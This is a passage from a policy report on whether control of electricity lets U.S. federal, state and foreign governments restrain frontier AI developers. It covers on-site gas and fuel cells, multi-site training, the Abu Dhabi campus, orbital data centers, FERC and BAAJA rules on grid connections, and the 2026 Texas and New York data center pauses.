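The possible fines probably would not have deterred xAI. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* puts the penalties the NAACP is seeking at up to about €107,000 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a violation, the maximum would be about €2.9 million a day. Idling the computers that 495 MW can power, after allowing for cooling and other overhead, would cost roughly $8 million a day. An injunction would be a much stronger sanction,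 although less so now that the site can draw on the grid.

This is the best-documented case of a frontier developer generating power before it had permits, and it counts against the view that control of electricity gives governments control of developers. Mississippi could have required a permit before the turbines ran and chose not to. The EPA said permits were necessary, but the Justice Department then fought a lawsuit that would have enforced them. The most serious threat to xAI's power supply came from a private organization, the NAACP, whose suit concerns air pollution and not how xAI trains or tests Grok. The only official who cited Grok in the dispute did so to protect the turbines.

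### Fuel cells, solar panels and batteries

A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy, the main supplier to data centers, says its cells are quieter than gas turbines, pollute the air less and take less time to install than many conventional power projects. They still emit some pollution and need gas, so they do not free a developer from air regulators or pipelines.

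SpaceX has proposed a much bigger installation than xAI's turbines. On 13 November 2026 it applied to Texas's environmental agency to install about 4.3 GW of Bloom fuel cells at Starbase, its launch site in southern Texas, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Plans 4.3GW Texas AI Data Centre Powered by Bloom Fuel Cells*. It had also applied for 35 gas turbines there with a combined capacity of 748 MW. The announced budget of $24 billion fits the turbines much better than the fuel cells. At $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, it would pay for about 630 MW, which would draw some 760 MW with cooling and other overhead. Enough equipment to use 4.3 GW would cost well over $100 billion, so most of the fuel cells are either meant for a later expansion or part of an ambition that SpaceX has not yet funded.

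SpaceX also cannot count on getting the state's air permit. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to stop data center approvals until the state passes a law to protect residents, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX veut construire un data center géant de 24 milliards de dollars*.

Solar panels need neither an air permit nor a pipeline, but they need a lot of land. If the panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, supplying one gigawatt around the clock would take at least four gigawatts of panels. At six acres per megawatt, they would cover 24,000 acres, more than 50 times the area of the Starbase campus. The batteries would have to store about 14 gigawatt-hours to get through a 14-hour winter night, and more for a run of cloudy days. A builder could use gas generators for the cloudy days instead, but would then need an air permit.

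Cleanview found in February that almost no developers planned to build renewable energy in the short term, though their announcements often mention it. About three-quarters of the generating equipment Cleanview could identify ran on gas. A developer that wants power within two years has little reason to first assemble 24,000 acres for a solar farm, and a county board that opposes solar farms can refuse the land use.

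### One training run at several sites

A developer can also reduce the power it needs in any one place by splitting a training run across several sites. In the simplest method, each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange and average their changes so the copies stay identical.

The exchange can take longer than the training. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each change takes up two bytes. A site then has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Over a fiber link that carries one terabit per second, that takes:

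16 terabits ÷ 1 terabit per second = 16 seconds

If each training step takes 20 seconds and the chips then wait 16 seconds for the exchange, they sit idle 44 percent of the time. A link 20 times as fast would cut idle time to about 4 percent. Distance matters much less than bandwidth, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of fiber in about five thousandths of a second.

Exchanging changes less often also helps. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on eight groups of machines that ran separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The model was as good as one trained in the ordinary way, with about 500 times less communication. In the example above, one exchange every 500 steps would waste less than 0.2 percent of the chips' time. But the models in the experiment had at most 400 million parameters, and the method may lose some quality at a trillion.

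Real runs offer some support. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on as many as 14 machines across three continents. The chips were computing 83 percent of the time, or 96 percent when all the machines were in the United States. This is evidence that slow links between continents need not ruin a small run, but 14 machines with eight chips each draw only about 0.2 MW. Google's Gemini runs were much bigger and used several data centers, so they are better evidence that a frontier developer can split a run between cities. However, Google reported that its own network was fast enough for the ordinary method, in which the sites exchange changes after every step.

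If a developer divides a training run that needs 1.2 GW equally among 12 sites, a county that refuses one site removes only 100 MW, which the developer can probably find elsewhere. But every site still needs a power supply, and a state with several of the sites could threaten all of those in its territory at once.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest plan for building abroad is in the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42, with a first phase of 1 GW. The campus was to run on nuclear, solar and gas power, which in Abu Dhabi comes mainly from state-controlled companies. At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

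Much less than that exists so far. The first phase is a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, and its first 200 MW were due to open in 2026. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes officials who put the figure at 500 MW by the end of the year. Either would be smaller than the largest American sites already running. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Emirati officials now plan to spread the later phases across the country. Some buildings may be built underground, and air defenses will add to the cost. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

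The UAE has electricity, land and money, but it cannot make NVIDIA's chips. American export rules apply to the chips wherever they go, so sending them to Abu Dhabi requires the Commerce Department's permission, no matter who owns or powers the data center. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its ties with China on AI and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. The UAE gets computing power for its own agencies and companies, and a place in an industry that it hopes will partly replace oil.

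Washington used its control of chips to obtain a promise about AI from the UAE, which supplies the electricity. That supports the view that chips matter more than electricity. Once the chips are running, however, the UAE controls the electricity, the land and the guards. An American developer that moves there to escape a slow utility needs both governments to stay friendly with it and with each other.

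### Data centers in orbit

In the right orbit, a satellite's solar panels can be in sunlight almost all the time, so an orbital data center would need no grid connection, gas or batteries for long nights. It would have to radiate its heat away, since there is no air or water to carry it off. Powering a 100 kW rack of Blackwell chips would take roughly 250 square meters of solar panels, and cooling it would take about 120 square meters of radiator at room temperature. With one rack per satellite, a gigawatt of computing would need about 10,000 satellites. They would have to exchange data constantly to train a single model, so they would probably be better suited to answering users' requests.

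On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, partly approved SpaceX's application for up to a million satellites to work as data centers. IBTimes UK's *'Probably Reaches 8 to 10GW'* says that the first must be operating by November 2033, a tenth by 2035 and all by 2040. Musk said in September that he was highly confident of launching AI computers in 2027, but the first legal deadline is six years later, and SpaceX has not shown what a gigawatt in orbit would cost.

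For now, the project increases SpaceX's need for electricity on the ground. According to the permit application for the fuel cells, the Starbase campus would be used to train an AI model for the satellite network. Orbital data centers would also depend heavily on the federal government, because an American company needs federal licenses to launch satellites and to communicate with them.

### Who can still refuse

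| Alternative | Progress so far | Governments that can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines and engines | Close to 4 GW operating in the United States | State air regulators; state or federal pipeline authorities; courts enforcing the Clean Air Act |
| Fuel cells | 4.3 GW proposed at one site | The same as for gas turbines |
| Solar panels with batteries | Almost none planned for AI sites in the short term | Counties and other land-use authorities; state air regulators if there is backup gas |
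| Training at several sites | Google has trained Gemini across metropolitan areas | Local and state authorities at each site, but only for part of the run |
| Building in the UAE | 200 to 500 MW due in 2026 | The UAE government; the US Commerce Department |
| Data centers in orbit | Partial FCC approval | The FCC and the federal agency that licenses launches |

Leaving the grid mostly shifts a developer's dependence to another authority, but the developer can often choose one that is willing to help. xAI needed only one state within a mile of its data center to let it run turbines without permits. A utility or grid operator that delays a connection must now take into account that customers can start on gas and connect later.

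The federal government loses less control than the states do when developers leave the public grid. The Clean Air Act applies to gas turbines and fuel cells in all 50 states, so a developer cannot escape a strict federal rule by moving from New Jersey to Texas. A developer that moves to Abu Dhabi escapes the EPA but still needs the Commerce Department's approval to get chips, and one that moves to orbit still needs the FCC's approval. A president who wanted to restrain developers could use all three agencies. In Southaven, though, the federal government has so far used its lawyers to keep the turbines running.

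## Federal authority over grid connections and transmission lines

A developer that first runs its data center on its own gas turbines, as xAI did, may still want a grid connection later. How soon it gets one depends partly on FERC and partly on whether anyone can build more high-voltage lines. Since October 2025, FERC, the Energy Department and Congress have tried to speed up grid connections and line construction and to make data centers pay for them.

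### Why a long line takes years

A company that wants to build a transmission line across several states usually needs to have it included in a regional plan. Since 2011, FERC has required utilities to plan within their regions and coordinate with neighboring ones. Some people in the industry think these requirements have done little to get large interstate lines built, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

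Planners who agree that a line is useful may still disagree about who should pay for it. Suppose a $2 billion line would save customers in one state $1.5 billion and customers in another $1 billion. The line is worth building, but if each state's share of the bill depends on its benefit, each has a reason to understate that benefit. A third state may gain only a lower risk of blackouts, which is hard to price. If planners count that benefit, more lines look worthwhile, but some customers pay for a line that never lowers their bills.

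The builder of a transmission line then needs approval for the route. According to PV Tech's *Removing the barriers to US transmission reform*, every state along the route has to approve its own part, except in corridors that the federal government has designated as nationally important. A state that the line only crosses has to host the towers but may get little of the electricity. The builder also has to buy land rights from hundreds of owners, or get the legal power to take those rights, and opponents can challenge each approval in court.

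State regulators and courts have repeatedly blocked the Grain Belt Express transmission line. The line would run 804 miles and carry wind power from Kansas to Missouri, Illinois and Indiana at a cost of $11 billion, according to Heatmap's *Site of Idaho's Lava Ridge Wind Project May Be Used for SMRs* (2025). Kansas approved its part of the route in 2013. Missouri's utility commission refused in 2015, mainly because it doubted the state needed the line, and again in 2017, because the company did not have consent from every county on the route. The Missouri Supreme Court overturned the second refusal in 2018, and the commission approved the line in March 2019. Illinois approved it in 2015 and again in 2023, but an appeals court reversed those approvals in 2018 and 2024.

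In July 2025, when construction seemed close, Missouri's attorney general asked the commission to reconsider. Senator Josh Hawley said that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had promised to stop the project, and later that month the Energy Department canceled a conditional $4.9 billion loan guarantee.

A developer that can build a campus in under two years will look for a site where the existing grid needs only a substation or a short line, rather than wait for a long transmission line. Long lines matter more for how many campuses a region can eventually power, so blocking one is a poor way to pressure a particular company.

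### Whether FERC may decide how data centers connect

Much of the federal activity began with co-location, which means placing a data center beside a power plant and wiring it to the plant's side of the grid connection. In November 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have let a Pennsylvania nuclear plant increase its supply to an adjacent Amazon data center from 300 MW to 480 MW. Mondaq's *From Rejection to National Rulemaking* (2026) describes how federal policy changed over the following 18 months as the Energy Department, the White House and Congress took up the question.

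On 23 October 2025 the Energy Department proposed that FERC write rules for connecting loads of 20 MW or more. It acted under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the energy secretary propose rules to FERC but leaves the decision to the commissioners. The law firm White & Case reports that the department claimed federal jurisdiction over large loads that connect directly to the interstate transmission system.

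States also have a strong claim to authority over data center connections, because a data center is a retail customer and states regulate retail service. According to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*, the Department of Energy maintained that connecting a load of hundreds of megawatts to an interstate line "falls squarely within" FERC's authority. FERC already regulates how power plants connect to the same lines, which supports the department's case. But states' authority over retail service would be much weaker if federal officials could decide which customers connect and when. The department said it would leave local distribution and the siting of power plants to the states. Energy Secretary Chris Wright justified the proposal partly by the need to stay ahead of China in AI.

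FERC did not answer with a single national rule. It started with PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator.

### Three ways to take less from the grid

In December 2025 FERC found that PJM's terms for co-located loads were unjust and unreasonable. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), FERC told PJM to create three transmission services for customers that are willing and able to limit what they draw from the grid. For a 1,000 MW data center next to an 800 MW power plant, PJM's ordinary service would reserve enough grid capacity for the full 1,000 MW.

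| Service | What the site could draw from the grid | When it would have to cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Interim non-firm | Up to 1,000 MW until the upgrades for ordinary service are ready | When the grid is short of capacity |
| Firm contract demand of 200 MW | Up to 200 MW at any time | When its own plant fails, because it may not exceed 200 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand of 200 MW | Up to 200 MW when there is room | When the grid is short, possibly to zero |

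The interim service is probably the most valuable to a developer. If grid upgrades take two years, the developer could start using its servers in the meantime and accept occasional power cuts. But in June 2026 PJM and FERC were still working out the rates and detailed terms, so a developer could not yet be sure how often it would lose power or what the service would cost.

FERC also limited a discount for customers with their own power plants. PJM used to subtract the output of an on-site plant from a location's demand before calculating its transmission charges. A 500 MW data center with a 500 MW gas plant could therefore pay close to nothing for transmission, although the grid might have to supply the data center if the plant failed. Under the new rule, a location can subtract at most 50 MW, so the same data center would pay for the other 450 MW. Projects with contracts in place on 18 December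 2025 keep the old terms.

On 18 June 2026 FERC upheld most of this on rehearing, a procedure in which parties ask it to reconsider an order, but it made two changes. Data centers with behind-the-meter generation can also use the three new services, and some factories that run on steam from their own power plants are exempt from the 50 MW limit because they stop working when those plants do.

On the same day, FERC used section 206 of the Federal Power Act to order PJM and five other grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones within 60 days. Inside Climate News' *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* reports that the operators could decide how big a "large load" is and had 30 days to explain how they would find enough generation.

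By December all six grid operators had filed proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds similar tools in most of them, including upfront deposits, proof that a project is ready to build, and service that the operator can interrupt. The proposals differ on costs, curtailment and whether a data center must supply its own power. A developer can therefore still look for better terms in another region, though FERC can order changes to any of the proposals.

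### The limits FERC set on PJM

PJM had also proposed a stricter approach. Because its last capacity auction had left it short of generation, it wanted to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new power plants. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC objected that the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

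PJM's plan seems to differ from the December order in whether customers consent to limits. Customers choose the new services and accept limits in return for a faster or cheaper connection, whereas PJM would have imposed limits on data centers because they had not brought new generation. FERC's decision does not rule out every such requirement, but it makes it harder for a grid operator to impose one without the states.

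The GRID Savings Act, a separate Senate bill, would give FERC jurisdiction over connecting loads of 150 MW or more to the grid, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*. This would settle part of the argument and cover any frontier training site, but even this bill deals only with the connection, not with what the computers do.

FERC has gone further on reliability. In July 2024 a fault on a line in Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The sudden drop in demand left the grid with more generation than it needed, which can be as dangerous as having too little. In July 2026 FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for FERC's approval, to write standards for large computing loads. The first are due by 31 December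 2026, according to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

These standards could bind data centers directly. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC reliability jurisdiction over all "users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage system. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) thinks this may be the first time FERC has considered using that authority over a category of electricity consumers. A standard might require a site to stay connected during a brief fault or to limit how fast its demand changes. To meet the second requirement, engineers might have to schedule training runs differently, or they could install batteries and leave training unchanged.

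### The pledge to pay for power

In March 2026 large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to "provide for their own power needs" by securing dedicated supplies, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*. By late July the White House had added 187 utilities, electric cooperatives and data center developers to the pledge, along with 23 governors. POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* describes the commitments as nonbinding.

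Customers facing higher electricity bills cannot enforce such a promise, though a company may keep it anyway because breaking it would anger the White House and give counties another reason to refuse its next campus. Lawmakers in the PJM region cited the pledge in a letter to FERC arguing for a change in how PJM shares the cost of new lines. They said the current method would leave their constituents paying billions for upgrades that others needed.

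Existing federal policy may even have kept utilities from charging data centers the full cost. A 1994 FERC policy generally let them charge a transmission customer either for its share of the existing grid or for the new equipment it needed, whichever was higher, but not both. Suppose a campus's share of the existing grid is $40 million a year and its new substation and lines cost $25 million a year:

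Higher of the two: $40 million

Both together: $40 million + $25 million = $65 million

An opinion article in Utility Dive argued that FERC could read the policy more generously, because the existing network and the new equipment are separate facilities and a data center needs both. If FERC read it narrowly, a developer could promise to pay its full costs, but the utility would have no approved way to bill for them.

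### What BAAJA changed

BAAJA, the federal permitting law, passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026 and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. It directs FERC to make data centers pay both kinds of transmission cost. A utility must also subtract what a data center pays for its own new equipment from what it collects from other customers, so that it doesn't recover the same cost twice. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that data centers would pay about $3.5 billion more a year, according to Grist's *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*. That annual total for the whole industry is less than the $3.9 billion that one finished one-gigawatt site would lose in a six-month delay.

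FERC almost certainly has 90 days, until 3 March 2027, to revise its pricing policy and propose a rule. It then has a year to issue the final rule. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* (2026), which describes the signed act, reports this schedule, and Grist also gives 90 days for the proposal. Other published accounts give 270 days, a figure from the bill that senators introduced on 30 September. That bill allowed FERC 270 days to revise the policy, another 270 to propose a rule and a year to finish it, or about two and a half years in all.

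FERC may struggle to issue the required rules on time. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, says the main question is the order in which the commission should tackle its new workload. Gretchen Kershaw of Grid Strategies counted about seven rules due in a year and a half, while FERC's last big set of transmission reforms took two years to get from proposal to final rule.

The act also tries to speed up approval of transmission lines. In 2005, Congress gave FERC "backstop" authority to approve some lines that states had not approved, but courts soon restricted it. According to Grist, BAAJA lets a builder seek approval from FERC if a state has neither approved nor refused a line within a year. This should help when states put off a decision, but it may not have saved the Grain Belt Express, since Missouri refused that line and the Illinois approvals failed in court.

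The act also gives FERC 180 days to write a rule on planning transmission lines between regions, and it lists the benefits FERC should count when dividing the lines' cost. Kershaw called this a historic change because it deals with planning, permits and payment together. In T&D World's *BAAJA to Change U.S. Energy Permitting, but Bottlenecks Remain*, an analyst at the research firm Wood Mackenzie says that cost allocation "remains unsolved" because FERC, the grid operators and the states still have to settle it in their usual slow proceedings. Both may be right, because the list gives FERC a firmer legal basis for charging a reluctant state, but someone still has to estimate the value of each benefit, and the state can dispute the estimate.

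Smaller provisions may produce results sooner. Companies can hang better cables on existing lines without a new federal environmental review. Agencies generally have 90 days after an environmental review to decide on the remaining federal permits, according to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). States also lose some of their power to stop pipelines, which matters to developers that burn gas on site. FERC approved the Constitution Pipeline to the Northeast in 2014, but New York refused it a water-quality certificate and the project is still stalled. For interstate pipelines and power lines, a state now has nine months instead of a year to decide on that certificate, and can consider only water quality.

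### New powers for the states in section 228

BAAJA added section 228 to the Federal Power Act. It bars utilities from passing the extra cost of serving a data center on to other customers, including the cost of new power plants. The data center must provide money or financial guarantees before the utility builds anything for it, and must cover any unrecovered costs if it leaves early. In the introduced bill, these protections covered loads of 20 MW or more. Legal 500 explains that a company could not avoid them by dividing 20 MW among several sites it controlled.

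The introduced version also set out what states could do with their authority over retail service:

- require a data center to build or buy enough new generation for its demand
- require it to accept limits on how much power it draws from the grid, or when
- give data centers higher rates and lower priority than other industry
- award service by competition to the projects that offer other customers the greatest benefit

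Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) summarizes the version that the Senate passed and the House then approved. The summary confirms that states can require new generation or limits on withdrawals, but does not mention lower priority or competitions.

The law requires data centers to cover their costs, but states decide whether a data center must bring its own power plant. In October FERC objected to PJM imposing such a requirement, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction, and two months later Congress confirmed that states could impose one. WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* quotes Energy Secretary Wright telling reporters about the law, "You've got to develop power to supply it," which overstates the federal requirement.

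Turbines take so long to arrive that a state could delay a site by years if it required a finished power plant before connection. Accepting a contract for a future plant would cause much less delay.

A competition for electricity service would make developers bid against each other, much as states now bid for data center campuses. A developer could offer cheaper power for households, a larger new power plant or deeper cuts in its own power use on hot afternoons. An offer to let outsiders test its models would not count under the introduced bill's criterion, because it does not benefit other electricity customers.

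### Emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the *Federal Power Act* (1920) lets the energy secretary act much faster than FERC normally can. In wartime or an emergency, such as one caused by a shortage or a sudden rise in demand, the secretary can order temporary connections and require companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity without first holding a hearing. An order that conflicts with an environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

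The department used this power in May 2025 to keep J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan, open past its planned closing date, and then renewed the order. It had also used the power for ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, during the February 2021 winter storm. The Texas grid's exemption from most FERC regulation therefore does not protect Texas data centers from this power.

If a grid was short of power and the energy secretary decided that a data center doing military work had to keep running, an emergency order could require a nearby plant to supply it or a utility to connect it temporarily. The Justice Department has already called Colossus 2 a matter of national security in the dispute over its turbines. The secretary would still have to show that the order addressed an actual emergency and served the public interest, and other customers who lost power could challenge it.

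Cutting off a developer's site would be harder to justify. The section mentions producing and moving electricity but does not directly cover ordering a customer to stop using it. In a real shortage, the secretary could get much the same result by requiring the utility to deliver scarce power to hospitals and homes. If electricity were plentiful and the secretary only disliked the developer's safety record, it is difficult to see what emergency the order would address. A site with enough gas turbines of its own might also keep running without grid power.

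Even a temporary order could be expensive for a developer. But each time an order expired, the secretary would need a new legal reason to issue another, and a judge might be suspicious of any order after the first.

### Refusing service because of how a model is trained

Suppose two developers each want a gigawatt from the same substation, have identical equipment and are equally willing to switch off, but only one lets outside experts test its models before release. FERC's main powers would give it no good reason to treat them differently.

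Besides unjust rates, section 205 of the Federal Power Act bans undue preference or prejudice. Discrimination is undue when a utility treats customers differently although they are alike in the ways that matter to the service. A utility can therefore charge more to a customer that needs a new line and less to one that accepts interruptions. If two AI developers cost the grid the same amount and put the same strain on it, a tariff that refused one of them because of its model would probably be the kind of discrimination FERC is supposed to prevent.

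FERC might answer that the law also requires it to serve the public interest, and that a dangerous AI model threatens the public far more than a badly designed tariff. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). The NAACP had asked FERC's predecessor to bar the companies it regulated from racial discrimination in employment. The Court held that "public interest" in the power and gas laws did not give the commission a general duty to promote the public welfare. The commission could consider job discrimination only where it affected matters within its authority, for example when illegal discrimination raised a company's costs and therefore its rates.

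By that reasoning, FERC could consider whether a training run would make electricity demand swing violently, but not whether the resulting model could help someone build a weapon. Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's own reading of its powers since the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine in 2024. Rob Gramlich of Grid Strategies said this was why BAAJA had to spell out tasks FERC was already doing. If FERC needed explicit authority to protect its transmission planning from legal challenge, it would need it far more to judge AI models.

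The ban on undue preference also protects developers from favoritism. A president who wanted to reward a friendly company could not properly have FERC move it ahead of an identical rival. But if FERC decided on the friendly company's paperwork faster, the rival would find it hard to prove favoritism.

FERC can lawfully influence mostly what AI developers pay, how long they wait to connect and whose power is cut first in a shortage. The effect on a company can still be very large. If FERC approves interim service that connects a gigawatt a year early, the developer can train a model a year sooner, whether or not anyone has checked that the model is safe.

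Congress could change the criteria FERC uses to make decisions. BAAJA already lets FERC put computing customers in a separate class for transmission charges. A later statute could divide that class by whether a developer had passed an outside safety test, and let those that had passed connect to the grid earlier.

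## State and local power to refuse or delay data centers

While FERC was still working out what data centers should pay for the grid, two governors stopped approving large ones without waiting for a new law. New York's governor paused environmental permits in July 2026. Texas's governor, who had supported the industry only months earlier, paused grid connections in August and environmental permits in September. Texas has more large AI sites than any other state, so it is the better test of whether a government can withhold electricity from companies that badly want it.

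### What Texas law already required

Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in 2025, had already made it harder to connect a very large customer to the grid. Applicants must prove control of a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). They must also accept being cut off from the grid during an emergency.

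A developer can tolerate that last rule. Three days without power would cost the owner of a finished one-gigawatt site about $64 million, less than 1 percent of what the site costs to own and run for a year. The rule would also be hard to use against a particular developer, because it takes effect when Texas is short of electricity, regardless of what the company has done. An official who declared an emergency to punish one company would have to justify it while the rest of the state had enough power.

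In June 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026).

### The August halt to grid connections

On 3 August Abbott wrote to the commission's chairman and the president of ERCOT, the state's grid operator, ordering an audit of every data center in ERCOT's connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward" (Jones Day, *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban*, 2026). In response, ERCOT that day postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of large loads, and stopped approving the energization of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, National Law Review reports.

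The timing was awkward for applicants, most of whom had until 24 July to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt to enter the study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT was supposed to classify their projects by 7 August. A one-gigawatt project would have put up $50 million. Under the commission's draft rules, a company that withdrew would get back only 20 percent of what was left after paying the utility's costs, so withdrawing a project of that size would lose it at least $40 million. That is a lot for a speculator with a land option, but the owner of a finished one-gigawatt site loses about as much in two days of delay.

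Abbott could act this quickly because the governor of Texas appoints the utility commissioners, who oversee ERCOT, and nobody at the commission or ERCOT resisted. But Abbott can withdraw his letter just as quickly. Gina Hinojosa, who was running against him, pointed out that his pause "could be for one day," as Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026) reported. The state's Republican agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, wanted legislation and called the order "all hat and no cattle," according to The Texas Tribune.

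The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said it hoped the audit would separate responsible companies from the rest. It may have expected a short pause. Its members with real projects would also benefit if the audit removed weaker applicants from a queue that Texas officials considered inflated.

According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the halt might not apply in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. A project that moved to one of those counties would also be on a grid where FERC regulates transmission, which would reduce the state's influence over the project.

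As of 28 November, nearly four months later, National Law Review had found no notice lifting the grid halt. A finished one-gigawatt site that waited the whole time would have lost about $2.5 billion, but it is unclear whether any frontier developer had one. Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the eight buildings at Abilene, where OpenAI trains models, were complete. Kern reports that Epoch AI estimates the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. If Epoch AI is right, the campus grew by a third during the halt. Its builders may have had approval before August or powered the new buildings from the site's own gas plant. In either case, the halt mostly affected projects further back in the queue.

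### What data centers told ERCOT

Besides checking that the Batch Zero projects were ready to build, ERCOT surveyed 461 data centers about their effects on the state. The questions covered subsidies, on-site power, water and cooling, effects on neighbors, and ownership. KERA News reports that 247 of the data centers had asked for at least 75 MW and the other 214 for between 25 and 75 MW.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott said he needed the audit because some data centers had not complied with the commission's earlier survey of water and power use (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). This time he threatened to deny a grid connection to any project that failed to comply. By early December, 95 percent of the projects had answered the survey, which had grown to more than 250 questions (KEDT, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*,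 2026).

ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential. It then asked the companies for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and location. By 3 December, companies had indicated they would agree for only six of more than 400 projects. ERCOT offered to publish the county instead of the exact coordinates, but disclosure remained optional. Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman urged the companies to agree. "Obviously you're trying to show you're a good neighbor going into the legislature," she said.

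Ninety-five percent of developers answered the survey when silence could lose them a grid connection, but only six projects volunteered to publish answers when they faced no such risk. This is some of the best evidence that control of electricity gives a state influence over developers. The comparison isn't perfect, since publishing an answer is a bigger step than giving it in confidence. Answering 250 questions is also a small demand, so the survey does not show that developers would have accepted an expensive condition, such as delaying a model's release, to keep their places in the queue.

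ERCOT's ownership questions suggest that a state could find out more about AI development than it has tried to. Developers often build through other companies, so ERCOT may have learned who is behind projects whose backers the public cannot identify. ERCOT could also have asked whether a site would train frontier models or only run them for customers, but Abbott's instructions did not call for that.

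### The September halt to environmental permits

On 21 September Abbott closed most of the gaps in his first order. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data center projects until ERCOT finished its review. His letter said that, in the meantime, "no other state agency shall move forward with regulatory approvals related to data centers" (FOX 26 Houston, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*).

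Data center campuses outside ERCOT's region or off the grid still need state environmental permits. Texas therefore blocked nearly every legal way to build a new large data center for almost two months.

Some construction permits were still going through during the second halt, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed in October. The agency suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune article. The two groups also reported that the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants within days of Abbott's letter. His press secretary replied that "no permits have been approved." Both statements could be true, because a preliminary approval does not let anyone build.

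Texas stopped approving the permits that matter most to frontier developers. Cleanview, which checks the state's air permit database every day, saw no approvals for data center gas plants for almost two months, according to its founder in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). Abbott then lost re-election on 3 November. Ten days later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about community impacts. By 16 November the agency was issuing permits again, although ERCOT had not finished the audit.

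Within days the agency approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants, nearly three-quarters of the on-site gas capacity that all American data centers were running in October. One permit covers the 35 turbines that SpaceX wants at Starbase. Thomas describes SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to get permits and build before new rules arrive. The investment bank TD Cowen called the approvals a "lame duck permitting push" and thought they would lead Democrats to press Hinojosa to be firmer, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

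By late November a developer in Texas could therefore get permission to burn gas but apparently not to connect a large data center to ERCOT's grid. This encourages companies to build their own power plants, which Abbott already wanted. ERCOT could not cut power in an emergency to a site with no grid connection, so the state loses one kind of control over developers it pushes off the grid.

ERCOT plans to file two reports by 10 December, one listing the projects that remain eligible for Batch Zero and the other covering community impacts. The utility commission is due to discuss both on 17 December.

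### New York's one-year moratorium

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on data centers on 14 July. Her executive order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year. The pause applies to projects that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). The words "can consume" should make it harder for a company to avoid the order by opening a big site at low power and expanding later. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) lists exceptions for hospitals, research centers and education facilities.

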